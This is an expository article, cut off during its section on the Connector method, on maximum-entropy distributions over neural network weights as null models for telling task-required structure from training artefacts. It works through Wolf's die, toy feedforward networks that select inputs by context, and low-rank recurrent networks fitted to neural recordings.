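# Maximum-entropy distributions over network weights as a null model for learned structure

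## What a maximum-entropy null model over weights is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, passes it through layers of arithmetic that use the weights, and returns an output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a collection of examples. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the full list of weights, L(w) is the loss and η is the step size.

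Trained weights have structure that freshly randomised weights lack. For instance, groups of neurons may come to respond to the same inputs, or a few coordinates may grow far larger than the rest. Sometimes the task requires such a pattern, and no network without it could give the correct outputs. But the pattern may also be a by-product of gradient descent or of the initial weights, in which case a different procedure could have reached an equally good network without it. Examining the one trained network more closely does not show whether the pattern is required or a by-product.

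A null model is a distribution that keeps some stated properties of a system and is otherwise random, so that researchers can compare the real system against it. For weights, the property to keep is that the network performs the task. A maximum-entropy null model over weights is therefore the most random distribution over weight settings that meets this condition, and researchers check whether the trained network looks like a typical draw from it.

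### Jaynes's principle

The "most random" distribution is the one with the greatest entropy, defined as −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ for probabilities pᵢ. A fair die has entropy ln 6, about 1.79, which is the maximum for six faces, while a die that always lands on six has entropy zero. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed a rule of inference based on entropy, which is to use the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that agree with what one knows. Any other choice adds an assumption that the information does not support. Jaynes showed that the usual formulas of statistical mechanics, the physics of heat and of large numbers of particles, follow from this rule alone.

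The general solution takes only a few lines, which Rau (2008), in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, sets out for dice. Suppose a trial has n possible results. Let qᵢ be the probability of result i before any constraint comes in; for a die, symmetry gives qᵢ = 1/6. This starting distribution is the reference measure. The information consists of averages: each of several quantities Gₐ has a known average gₐ, so that Σᵢ pᵢGₐ(i) = gₐ. The quantity to maximise is the entropy relative to the reference measure,

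S(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which for a uniform q is the ordinary entropy minus a constant. The method of Lagrange multipliers subtracts from S one term per constraint, with an unknown coefficient λₐ (and a further one, μ, for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1), and sets the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

−ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − 1 − μ − Σₐ λₐGₐ(i) = 0.

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = (1/Z) qᵢ exp(−Σₐ λₐGₐ(i)),

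where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The λₐ follow from the requirement that the averages come out right, which is the same as −∂ln Z/∂λₐ = gₐ. Entropy is a strictly concave function, so there is only one maximum.

Rau's smallest example is a loaded die, where all we know is that six comes up twice as often as one. The formula gives a probability of 0.107 for one, 0.214 for six and 0.170 for each of the other faces. Faces two to five are equally likely because the constraint doesn't distinguish them. More generally, Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimax entropy* that every prediction of a maximum-entropy model must come from the features the modeller put in, since the procedure has removed every other source of order. This property also makes it suitable as a null model.

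### Wolf's die

The Swiss astronomer Rudolph Wolf (1816–1893) threw a die 20,000 times and recorded the results. Jaynes discussed the data in a 1978 survey of the maximum-entropy method, and Rau works through the analysis numerically. The table compares Wolf's frequencies with those of a fair die and those of a maximum-entropy distribution with two constraints. The last column gives the solution of the equations above.

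| Face | Observed | Fair die | Two constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1623 | 0.1667 | 0.1643 |
| 2 | 0.1725 | 0.1667 | 0.1696 |
| 3 | 0.1449 | 0.1667 | 0.1412 |
| 4 | 0.1421 | 0.1667 | 0.1457 |
| 5 | 0.1818 | 0.1667 | 0.1866 |
| 6 | 0.1966 | 0.1667 | 0.1926 |

The fair die is the null model with no constraints, and it fails badly. The entropy of the observed frequencies is only 0.006769 below the maximum, but the probability that a fair die would produce a gap that large in 20,000 throws is about 10⁻⁵⁶. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the misfit between observed and expected counts, is 271, where a fair die would give about 5. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, Jaynes (1989) reports noticing that the number of throws times the entropy gap was in every case half of chi-squared, so the two measures are equivalent.

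The die was not fair, so Jaynes asked what could be physically wrong with it. The maker hollows out the spots, and six spots take away more ivory than one, which shifts the centre of gravity and favours the high faces. That suggests constraining the average of G₁(i) = i − 3.5, which is zero for a fair die and was 0.0983 for Wolf's. A perfect cube is also hard to make, because the last cut tends to leave one dimension slightly off. Faces three and four, which are opposite each other, both came up too rarely, as they would if the die were a little long in that direction. The matching quantity G₂ equals 1 on faces one, two, five and six and −2 on three and four, and its average was 0.1393.

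With these two constraints, the chi-squared misfit falls from 271 to about 9, with roughly 200 of the drop coming from the shape constraint alone. Chance would produce a remaining misfit this large about 2.5% of the time, so the two-constraint model also fails at the usual 5% threshold, and Rau infers a further, very small imperfection in his lecture notes. Rau (2010), in *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system*, applies a stricter test to the same data, under which each added parameter must reduce chi-squared by well over ln 20,000, or about 10. The two physical constraints reduce it by an average of 131 each. Three more parameters would fit the frequencies perfectly but reduce it by an average of only 3 each, so this test does not justify adding them. The evidence for a third defect therefore depends on the test, but any reasonable test would show that the die was not fair.

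The frequencies did not match those of a fair die, so the constraints were missing some influence. Rau stresses that statistics can be used to rank two proposed sets of constraints, but not to come up with them. Jaynes came up with his by thinking about the ivory the die was made of and the saws used to cut it. Once the candidates have been listed, Carcamo and colleagues suggest choosing the features that lower the maximum entropy most. For Wolf's die, that would mean picking the constraint for the die's shape before the one for its spots.

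Neuroscientists already use maximum-entropy distributions in this way. *Maximum entropy models as a tool for building precise neural controls* (Savin and Tkačik, 2017) describes the procedure for recordings of many neurons at once. Researchers choose some simple statistics, such as each neuron's firing rate, and fit the maximum-entropy distribution to them. They then draw many artificial recordings from this distribution and measure in each some feature that the constraints did not fix. The spread of that feature across the artificial recordings shows how surprising its real value is. For example, real populations are completely silent more often than a model with only the firing rates predicts, so the neurons cannot be independent. Researchers can make the null stricter by adding constraints one at a time. When the feature stops being surprising, the statistics constrained so far are enough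 to account for it.

### From dice to weights

For a network, the "result" of a trial is an entire weight setting w, and the reference measure q(w) is a distribution over weight settings that counts as having no structure. For a die, the natural reference measure is uniform over the six faces, but no uniform distribution exists over all real numbers, so real-valued weights need a different one. The common choice makes each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and some standard deviation, called the weight scale. The results can depend heavily on that choice.

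The task constraint, the condition that the network performs the task, comes in two versions. In the exact version every network must perform it. All the weight settings that perform the task to the required standard form the solution set, and the maximum-entropy distribution is simply q restricted to that set and rescaled. In the average version only the mean loss over the whole distribution has to equal some value. The derivation above then applies with the loss as the single constrained quantity, and gives the Gibbs distribution,

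p(w) = (1/Z) q(w) exp(−βL(w)),

where β plays the part of the multiplier: the larger β is, the lower the average loss. This is the form that researchers sample around trained language models.

Constraints that permit some tolerance fall between the exact and average versions. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, distinguish these approximate constraints from exact ones. With continuous weights, a little tolerance is often unavoidable, because the settings with a loss of exactly zero may have zero probability under q. The exact and average versions are also mathematically related. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved that if one draws many independent samples from a reference density and learns only the average of some quantity across them, the distribution of any single sample approaches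 the exponential form. So if we draw many networks from q and keep the set only if its average loss has the required value, a single network picked from the set approximately follows the Gibbs distribution.

For example, suppose a network has 10,000 weights, its output is their sum, and the task is to output 1. Let the reference measure give each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, so that an untrained network's output is typically off by about 10. The exact constraint keeps the settings that sum to 1. An average constraint on the squared error, with β large, keeps settings that sum to very nearly 1. If one instead constrained the average *output* to be 1, the exponential formula would shift each weight's mean to 0.0001 and change nothing else. The outputs would average 1 but still scatter by about 10, and fewer than one network in a hundred would land within 0.1 of the target. Constraining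 the average loss is safer because a loss cannot be negative, so one network's error cannot cancel another's. At most a tenth of the networks can have a loss of ten times the average or more.

The same toy example illustrates the kinds of structure that a trained network can show. Forced structure is a property shared by every member of the solution set. Here, every network that does the task has a mean weight of 0.0001. Typical structure is a property shared by nearly all of the solution set when it is weighted by the reference measure. In almost every solution, about 5,000 of the weights are negative, within a hundred or so, and the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of squares) is close to 10. These properties are not forced, because a network with 10,000 equal positive weights also does the task perfectly, but such networks make up a vanishingly small share of the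 solutions.

Gradient descent finds that network if it starts from zero. The gradient of the loss is the same for every weight, so each step adds the same amount to all of them, and they all end at 0.0001. The trained network has no negative weights and a weight vector of length 0.01, a thousandth of the typical value. Its uniformity is training-specific structure, meaning a property found in networks trained by one algorithm but not typical of the solution set. Comparing the network with the null model reveals this. A researcher who had only the trained network might well have concluded that weights must be equal to add up to 1.

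If the same algorithm starts from a random draw from the reference measure, each step still moves all the weights by the same amount, so for this network the algorithm projects the starting point onto the set of solutions. The result follows the maximum-entropy distribution exactly, and the misfit disappears. The first comparison therefore detected the combined effect of the starting point and gradient descent. A misfit in weights has more possible causes than one in dice. The task constraint may leave out something the network has to do, the algorithm or its starting point may cause the misfit, or the reference measure may be unsuitable. If the weight scale in the toy example were far below 0.0001, nearly equal weights would be typical.

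When a trained network matches the null model on some property, the task and the reference measure are enough to explain that property. Training may still have shaped the network's other properties, because each comparison tests only one statistic. Two networks with the same number of negative weights, for example, may differ in almost everything else.

### Why the most random distribution?

Many distributions satisfy any given set of constraints, and the main objection to the method is that there is no special reason to think the most random one is true. *Minimum entropy distributions for binary systems with known means and pairwise correlations* (Albanna, Hillar and colleagues, 2022) examines how low the entropy of a set of on-off units can be when their averages and pairwise correlations are fixed. The minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, whereas the maximum typically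 grows in proportion to the number itself. For example, a hundred independent fair coins have 100 bits of entropy, but some distribution with fewer than 9 bits has exactly the same averages and pairwise correlations. That distribution gives nearly all of the possible patterns zero probability.

Jaynes's reply (1957) is that the maximum-entropy distribution is the best estimate from the stated information, whether or not experiment agrees with it. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives a similar rationale, that the distribution adds as few assumptions as possible about whatever the evidence leaves open. On this view, a failed prediction, like that of the fair die, reveals something about the information and doesn't count against the principle. That would be suspect in a theory of how the world is, but it is appropriate for a null model, because nobody proposes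 that gradient descent really draws networks from the maximum-entropy distribution.

The mathematical part of the reply is the entropy concentration theorem. If a die is thrown N times, the number of different sequences that produce given frequencies is N!/(N₁!⋯N₆!), where N₁ to N₆ count how often each face appears. For large N this is roughly exp(N × entropy). If two sets of frequencies both satisfy the constraints but differ in entropy by 0.001, then in 20,000 throws about e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as many sequences produce the higher-entropy set. Almost all the sequences compatible with the constraints therefore have frequencies very close to the maximum-entropy ones. A low-entropy alternative like the 9-bit distribution over coins is possible, but seeing it in practice would be a reason to look for what produced it.

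There is also some empirical support. Ferrari, Obuchi and Mora (2016), in *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity*, used an hour of recordings from 40 neurons in a salamander's retina. They fixed the firing rates and pairwise correlations within small groups of neurons, then compared the maximum-entropy distribution with distributions drawn at random from all those meeting the same constraints. In all 200 groups of eight neurons, the maximum-entropy distribution was closer to the real activity than the random distributions were on average. In a fair number of smaller groups it was further away, mostly where the neurons were strongly correlated. The result is encouraging, but the neurons were only weakly correlated on the whole, whereas a trained network's weights have to be closely coordinated to perform the task.

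The theorem also needs many independent trials. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle (2009)*, a numerical study of dice, found the maximum-entropy answers unreasonable when the known average came from only a few throws, and still unreasonable at twelve. A single trained network corresponds to one throw, so the theorem does not justify treating its measured loss as the mean of some distribution over networks. Van Campenhout and Cover's result also requires many trials. The exact version of the task constraint avoids this difficulty, because restricting the reference measure to the solution set is ordinary conditional probability. Whether a given property is typical under the restricted measure has to be worked out case by case.

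In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Jos Uffink (1996) examined a step that the theorem does not cover, the conversion of data into constraints on a distribution. Researchers usually do this by setting an expected value equal to an observed average. Uffink argued that Jaynes's justification for this rule is unsatisfactory and that other rules lead to very different probabilities. This is a serious objection for null models over weights. Suppose a trained network has a loss of 0.02. One null model contains all networks with a loss of at most 0.02, another is the Gibbs distribution with an average loss of 0.02, and a third might require only the same share of correct answers. All of them count as "performing the task as well as the trained network", but a property that is typical under one may be rare under another. Jaynes's reply gives no basis for choosing between them,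 so the researcher has to choose, and any finding that some structure is training-specific depends on that choice being sound.

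## A feedforward network that selects its input by context

People can attend to one feature of a scene and ignore another. In a common laboratory test, a subject watches coloured dots drift across a screen and reports either their colour or their direction, depending on a cue. Both features are visible on every trial, so the subject must base the answer on the cued feature and ignore the other. Neuroscientists call the cue the context, and the ability context-dependent selection.

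The context could weaken the irrelevant feature before it reaches the neurons that make the decision, or it could change how those neurons respond to features that arrive at full strength. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* points out that existing brain recordings do not distinguish these two mechanisms. Many neuroscientists therefore train an artificial network on the task and look for hints about the mechanism in its weights, but those weights also reflect the training procedure.

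The training procedure can greatly affect the structure of the learned weights. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares two ways of training networks on the same tasks, including judging whether a count is odd or even. One method adjusts the weights directly, and the other trains a small network that generates the weights of the large one. Singular value decomposition writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, and more repetitive weights need fewer patterns. A good reconstruction took 21 to 26 patterns for the directly trained weights and only 2 to 4 for the generated weights. Someone who saw only the generated weights might conclude that the tasks require very regular wiring, when the regularity came from the generator.

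In *Balancing structure and randomness* (2026), Ludwig Hruza and Srdjan Ostojic compute the maximum-entropy distribution over weights for a context-dependent selection task without training, then compare it with networks trained by gradient descent. Their networks are feedforward, meaning that signals never loop back. Each network has two layers of weights, one from the inputs to the hidden neurons and one from the hidden neurons to the output.

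### Neurons as repeated trials

Hruza and Ostojic compute a distribution over the weights of a single hidden neuron. These few weights set how strongly the neuron responds to each input and how strongly it drives the output. A whole network consists of many neurons whose weights are drawn independently from this distribution. If the output is the average of the neurons' contributions, then in a very wide network it equals the expected contribution of one neuron. The requirement that the network perform the task therefore becomes a set of constraints on expected values, which is the form the maximum-entropy formula needs.

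This removes one difficulty with applying Jaynes's principle to weights, the shortage of independent trials, because a single network with 10,000 hidden neurons now provides 10,000 trials. Van Campenhout and Cover's theorem therefore applies. If we draw very wide networks from the reference measure and keep only those that do the task, the weights of a neuron picked from one of them approximately follow the exponential formula.

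It also means that constraining the average output is safe. The average is taken over the neurons inside one network rather than over separate networks, so errors cancel in that network's output and it gives the right answer.

The distribution doesn't describe how particular neurons relate to each other. This limitation matters little in a two-layer feedforward network, because its hidden neurons have no connections among themselves.

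### Replacing the nonlinearity with gains

The hidden neurons are nonlinear. Without some nonlinearity, the context could not change how the network treats its other inputs, but nonlinear functions make the expected values hard to calculate. Hruza and Ostojic avoid this difficulty by mapping the nonlinear network onto a linear one in which the context multiplies each neuron's response by a number, its gain. They had presented these gain-modulated networks separately in March 2026 at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference (*Poster Session 2*, 2026).

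A rectified linear neuron, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, shows why such a replacement can work. Suppose context 1 adds 3 to the neuron's input, context 2 subtracts 3, and the stimulus adds an amount z between −1 and 1. The output is then 3 + z in context 1 and 0 in context 2, so the stimulus passes through with a gain of 1 in the first context and 0 in the second. The constant 3 cancels out of the network's output if neurons with positive and negative output weights balance. For a smooth nonlinearity, the gain is the slope of the curve at the point set by the context, and it can take any value in a range.

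Within each context the network is now linear in its stimuli. The replacement works best when the context changes a neuron's input much more than the stimulus does. If z could reach −5, the neuron would switch off for some stimuli in context 1, and no single gain would describe it.

### A two-context version solved by hand

The following example is a simplified version of this model. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two contexts, and the network should output x₁ in context 1 and x₂ in context 2. Each neuron has input weights u₁ and u₂, an output weight m, and a gain g(c) in each context c that is 0 or 1 with equal odds. The output is the mean over neurons of

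m g(c) (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂),

so the task constraint consists of four conditions:

E[m g(c) uₖ] = 1 if k = c, and 0 otherwise.

Under the reference measure, m, u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the weight scale, and are independent of each other and of the gains. Before the task is taken into account, a quarter of the neurons are active in both contexts, a quarter only in context 1, a quarter only in context 2, and a quarter in neither.

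Neurons with different gains must have different weights for the network to do the task. If the weights were independent of the gains, E[m g(c) u₁] would be half of E[m u₁] in either context, and the network could not pass x₁ in one context and block it in the other. Let r be the amount of x₁ that the neurons active in both contexts contribute to the output. The neurons active only in context 1 must then supply the remaining 1 − r, and the neurons active only in context 2 must contribute −r to cancel x₁ when it is irrelevant. The same holds for x₂ with the contexts reversed. The task does not fix r. With r = 0, the neurons active in only one context produce the whole output. With r = 1/2, the neurons active in both contexts always output half of x₁ plus half of x₂, and the others add half of the relevant input and subtract half of the irrelevant one.

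Maximising the entropy picks out one value of r. By symmetry there are only two different multipliers, a for the conditions whose target is 1 and b for those whose target is 0. With a plus sign in the exponent, so that a positive multiplier raises the average it belongs to, the solution is the reference measure times

exp( a m[g(1)u₁ + g(2)u₂] + b m[g(1)u₂ + g(2)u₁] ),

rescaled so that the total probability is 1. For a neuron active only in context 1 the exponent is m(au₁ + bu₂), and for one active in both it is (a + b)m(u₁ + u₂). When s is large, a small term αmuₖ in the exponent gives the product muₖ an average of about αs⁴, and each of the four kinds of neuron keeps its share of a quarter. The conditions become

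s⁴(2a + b)/4 = 1 and s⁴(a + 2b)/4 = 0,

with the solution a = 8/(3s⁴) and b = −4/(3s⁴).

The neurons active in both contexts then contribute a third of each input, so r = 1/3. In context 1, the neurons active only there add two thirds of x₁ and subtract a third of x₂, so the sum is x₁. The maximum-entropy distribution spreads the computation over all the neurons that can contribute to it. For large s, each group's contribution lowers the entropy by an amount proportional to the square of that contribution, so the total reduction for each input is proportional to (1 − r)² + 2r², which is smallest at r = 1/3.

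The average weights are zero in every group, so the structure is visible only in correlations. In a neuron active only in context 1, the large-s formulas give a correlation of 8/(3s²) between m and u₁, and −4/(3s²) between m and u₂. At s = 4 these are about 0.17 and −0.08. A researcher who pooled all the neurons instead of sorting them by gain would find a correlation of only about 0.04 between m and either input weight, and would miss the difference between the inputs.

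Hruza and Ostojic report a similar result for their full model. They start from a homogeneous distribution, with no groups of neurons, and find that maximising entropy under the task constraint produces populations, each with its own pattern of gains across contexts. The simplified version is less impressive in this respect because its gains of 0 and 1 divide the neurons into four kinds from the start. Only the differences between their weights emerge from the constraint.

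### How structure fades as the weight scale grows

In their full model, Hruza and Ostojic find that stimulus selectivity goes from structured to random as the weight scale grows, so the inputs a neuron responds to have less and less to do with its role in the task. The two-context example shows why. When the weight scale s is large, the task requires the product mu₁ to average about 8/3 across neurons active only in context 1, regardless of s. But the product varies from neuron to neuron by about s², which is 100 at s = 10, so an average of 8/3 is hardly noticeable.

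The table gives the numerical solution of the two-context example for several weight scales. Its correlations are for neurons active only in context 1.

| Weight scale s | m with u₁ | m with u₂ | Silent in both | Active in one | Active in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 1 | −1 | 0% | 74% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.44 | 17% | 59% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.24 | 23% | 53% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
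| 10 | 0.027 | −0.013 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

As s approaches zero, the reference measure allows so little weight that the distribution contains only the networks that do the task with the smallest sum of squared weights. These networks have no silent neurons, and each neuron's weights match its function exactly. For example, in a neuron active only in context 1, u₂ is always −0.27 times u₁. The value of r also falls, from 1/3 when s is large to 0.21 when s is near zero.

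When s is large, the structure is visible only in a very wide network. Detecting a correlation of 0.16 at twice its standard error takes about 150 neurons of the right kind, or 600 in total. At s = 10, detecting the correlation takes more than 22,000 neurons. The weights of a 1,000-neuron network could therefore look random to a researcher, even though the network depends on the small correlations in them.

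The scale also affects how well a network drawn from the distribution works. With 10,000 neurons and s = 4, a redrawn network multiplies the relevant input by 1 and the irrelevant one by 0, each with a typical error of about 0.12. With 100 neurons the error is about 1.2, which is larger than the signal. So for networks of modest width with large weights, drawing each neuron independently is not accurate enough, and the constraint must hold exactly for the network as a whole.

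### More contexts, fewer specialists

Hruza and Ostojic find a second transition when they increase the number of contexts. The maximum-entropy distribution contains populations that specialise in particular contexts when there are few contexts, and unspecialised populations with random patterns of gains when there are many.

The simplified model behaves similarly with C inputs and C contexts. When s is large, the gains stay random and the share of neurons active in exactly one context is C/2ᶜ, which is half for two contexts and about 1% for ten. This alone is not very informative, since the coin-flip gains of the reference measure already imply it.

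Small s is a better test because the task can then change the share of each gain pattern. With two contexts, as the table shows, 74% of the neurons are active in only one. But with three contexts, every neuron is active in exactly two, and with ten, every neuron is active in exactly five. The ten-context network spreads its neurons evenly over all 252 ways of choosing five contexts out of ten. Each neuron adds the five inputs that matter in its active contexts and subtracts the other five at 0.8 times the strength.

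A network of specialists needs larger weights because each neuron is inactive in most contexts. If each neuron worked in only one of ten contexts, a tenth of the network would have to produce the whole output in any given context. The sum of squared weights in such a network averages 20 per neuron, compared with about 11.5 for the network whose neurons are active in five contexts each. With two contexts the difference is much smaller. The average is 4 for a network made up only of specialists and 3.86 for the best mixture.

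In both models, specialised neurons disappear as the number of contexts grows. In the simplified model at small s, this happens between two and three contexts, but that threshold is an artefact of gains that can only be 0 or 1, and there is no reason to expect the same number in the full model or in a brain. Finding no specialised neurons in a network that handles many contexts needs no explanation in terms of training, because unspecialised neurons are the typical structure for such a task.

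### Agreement with gradient descent

Hruza and Ostojic claim that the maximum-entropy distribution matches the structure of networks trained with gradient descent, both qualitatively and quantitatively, across different learning regimes. Theorists usually distinguish a lazy regime, in which the weights start large and training barely changes them, from a rich regime, in which they start small and training reorganises them. If the match holds in both, most of the structure in these trained networks comes from the task and the weight scale, and little comes from the path that gradient descent took.

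How much the match proves depends on how the weight scale s was set. If s is fixed in advance, for instance at the standard deviation of the initial weights, the prediction has no free parameter. Adjusting s separately for each regime until the distributions agree makes the match weaker evidence, because the data were used to choose s. In the two-context example, any measured correlation between 0 and 1 would agree with some value of s, so a match on the correlation alone would prove nothing. The other statistics could still disagree, but they may be weak tests. At s = 2, 23% of neurons are silent under the null model and 25% under the reference measure, a difference that is barely detectable in a network of 1,000 neurons.

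The two-context example is simple enough to work out what gradient descent does. Suppose training starts from a random draw of the reference measure, leaves the gains alone, and uses the squared errors in the four conditions as the loss. Each step changes a neuron's m in proportion to its input weights, and its input weights in proportion to m. When s is large, small changes are enough. A neuron active only in context 1 ends up with the weights

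m + Pu₁ + Qu₂, u₁ + Pm and u₂ + Qm,

where P = 4/(3s²) and Q = −2/(3s²). The correlation between the new m and the new u₁ is 2P, or 8/(3s²), which is the maximum-entropy value.

In the lazy regime, the trained weights do match the null model, but this is expected. At s = 4, training changes a typical weight by less than a tenth of its size, so the network stays close to its random initialization, which was drawn from the reference measure. The toy network whose 10,000 weights had to add up to 1 behaved the same way when training started from the reference measure.

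The example gives a different answer in the rich regime, where the initial weights are tiny. The neurons active in both contexts learn first, because both contexts drive their growth and their weights grow √2 times as fast as the others. They stop growing when they pass half of each input in both contexts, which is the best they can do alone. The remaining neurons catch up only after that. In context 1 they learn to add half of x₁ and subtract half of x₂, so the network outputs x₁.

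This solution has r = 1/2, while the null model has r = 1/3 when s is large and 0.21 when s is near zero. No choice of weight scale makes 1/2 typical. Gradient descent also ends with squared weights about 10% larger than the minimum, because it never undoes what the first group of neurons learned. The value of r is therefore structure specific to training, and it results from the order in which the neurons learned.

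This example does not refute the match that Hruza and Ostojic report. Their neurons are nonlinear, so gradient descent may also be able to change the gains, which could let it reach solutions that the simplified version cannot. The disagreement in the example also reaches its full size only when the initial weights are extremely small. But the example suggests checking the full model for disagreement in quantities like r that the task does not determine and the weight scale can change only a little. Agreement on those quantities would be much stronger evidence than agreement on the overall amount of structure, which the weight scale controls directly.

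### Networks trained in other ways

Hruza and Ostojic describe their approach as independent of any particular learning algorithm. The calculation is independent because it involves no training, but some algorithms may still produce weights that don't resemble its result. The generated weights in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* are a likely example.

Researchers sometimes add constraints to training on purpose. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) constrains recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other, with different combinations of anatomical and functional data from the cortex. The entropy of the trained weights was between 3 and 6 in the most random variants and between 0.02 and 0.6 in the most ordered. The most random variants performed poorly on two of the tasks, and some of the most ordered performed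 well.

This is weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that good networks are as random as the task allows. A variant that fails the tasks is outside the solution set, so its high entropy is irrelevant. The study also measures how evenly the weights are spread within one network, not the entropy of a distribution over networks. The low-entropy variants had to satisfy the cortical constraints as well as the tasks, so a fair null model for them would include both. Comparing them with a null model constrained only by the tasks would mostly rediscover the cortical data that the researchers had put in.

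The choice of training algorithm can matter even without added constraints. A talk at CNS 2026, a computational neuroscience meeting, compared gradient descent with exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by a positive factor at every step instead of adding an amount to it. Exponentiated gradient has two properties that gradient descent lacks. It keeps positive weights positive, which respects Dale's law, the rule that a synapse doesn't switch between exciting and inhibiting its target. It also leads to log-normal weights, whose logarithms follow a Gaussian, as experiments find in the brain.

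In the two-context example, the Gaussian null model would flag a network trained by exponentiated gradient. At s = 1, the model predicts that m and u₁ have the same sign in about 80% of the neurons active only in context 1. Exponentiated gradient cannot change the sign of a weight, so if the signs start out random, the figure stays at 50%. The network can still learn the task by enlarging the weights of neurons whose signs agree and shrinking the others. The 50% counts as training-specific structure if the reference measure lets the signs vary freely. But if the researcher treats each weight's sign as a fixed fact about the neuron, as the law suggests for real synapses, the null model also predicts 50%.

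## Recurrent networks reconstructed from neural recordings

In the context-dependent task, populations of neurons followed from task constraints alone. Neuroscientists who study a real circuit usually start instead with recordings of some of its neurons, made while an animal performed a task, and want to know how the neurons connect. A common method is to train an artificial network until it reproduces the recorded activity, then examine its weights. But many sets of weights can produce the same activity, and training returns only one of them.

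In *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026) infer a distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. Their method, Connector, looks for the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the most random one that still reproduces the neural activity. The aim is for the distribution to keep only the structure that the activity requires.

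### Low-rank recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the activity at one moment affects the activity at the next. A network of K neurons has K² possible connections, or a million for K = 1,000, which is far too many to estimate from recordings. Connector therefore assumes that the matrix of connections is low-rank, meaning it is a sum of a few simple patterns. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose connections combine such patterns with a random part, and showed how to infer the collective activity from the connections. Connector omits the random part, which, as *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) explains, makes it possible to write the activity directly as a small system of equations.

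With a single pattern, the connection from neuron j to neuron i has strength mᵢnⱼ/K. Each neuron therefore has two numbers. Its n sets how strongly it drives a signal z that the whole network shares, and its m sets how strongly z drives it in return. The signal is a latent variable, which researchers have to infer because no electrode measures it. Without external inputs it follows

τ dz/dt = −z + (1/K) Σᵢ nᵢ tanh(mᵢz),

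where τ is a time constant and tanh is an S-shaped function that turns a neuron's input into its firing rate. A network with two patterns has two latent variables, and m and n become pairs of numbers.

Suppose each neuron's m and n are an independent draw from one distribution, as in the feedforward case. In a very large network the sum then becomes the expected value of n tanh(mz). Neurons with the same m all have the same factor tanh(mz), so only the average of their n matters:

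τ dz/dt = −z + E[ E[n|m] tanh(mz) ].

Here E[n|m] is the average n among neurons with a given m. The scatter of n around this average does not affect the dynamics.

For example, let m be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let n be 2m plus noise with variance S. The conditional mean of n given m is 2m, and the network has two stable states, at z = 1.34 and z = −1.34, so it can store a choice between two options. The stable states are the same for every S, but the correlation between m and n is 1 at S = 0, 0.89 at S = 1 and 0.20 at S = 100. In a network of finite size, the noise does not cancel completely. With 1,000 neurons, the remaining noise changes the drive on z at the stable states by about 0.02 when S = 1 and 0.22 when S = 100.

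The noise need not be Gaussian either. If a coin flip decides whether each neuron's n is 2m + 5 or 2m − 5, a plot of n against m shows two separate groups of neurons, but the stable states do not move. A researcher who found these groups in a fitted network could easily mistake them for two cell types with different roles in the memory.

### What the activity leaves undetermined

Kim and colleagues identify three reasons why recordings may not determine the distribution of weights. One is the choice of units for the latent variables. Doubling z while halving every m and doubling every n gives the same connections, since these depend only on the products of m and n. Several latent variables can likewise be replaced by any invertible linear mixture of them. This ambiguity is harmless because it only changes the description of the network.

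The recording may also be too uniform to determine m. If two latent variables always rise and fall together, researchers cannot tell from the data which one drives a given neuron. They also cannot distinguish the effect of a constant external input from a difference in the neuron's baseline. They can check for these problems after fitting, and more varied recordings can solve them. Estimating the whole distribution of m also requires many neurons.

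The remaining ambiguity is the scatter of n around its conditional mean. Longer recordings of normal activity do not reduce this ambiguity, because in a large network the scatter has no detectable effect on the activity. Connector uses maximum entropy to specify the scatter instead.

### A Gaussian with an unknown spread

Among all distributions of n with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, so for each m Connector uses a Gaussian centred on the conditional mean, with covariance S. This covariance describes how widely the components of n scatter and how they vary together. With one latent variable, it is the variance.

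The user has to choose S, because neither the recordings nor maximising the entropy determines it. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance S is ½ ln(2πeS), which grows without limit with S. S has the same role as the weight scale in the feedforward example. If the reference measure makes n Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S, independently of m, the maximum-entropy formula shifts the mean to what the activity requires and leaves the covariance unchanged.

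Connector first fits a low-rank network to the recordings, which gives the path of z over time and an estimate of each neuron's m. It then reproduces the distribution of m by training a flow, a neural network that turns random noise into samples from a learned distribution. It draws 1,000 artificial neurons from this flow and uses regression to find values of n that explain how z changes. After adding Gaussian noise with covariance S, it trains a second flow on the distribution of n given m.

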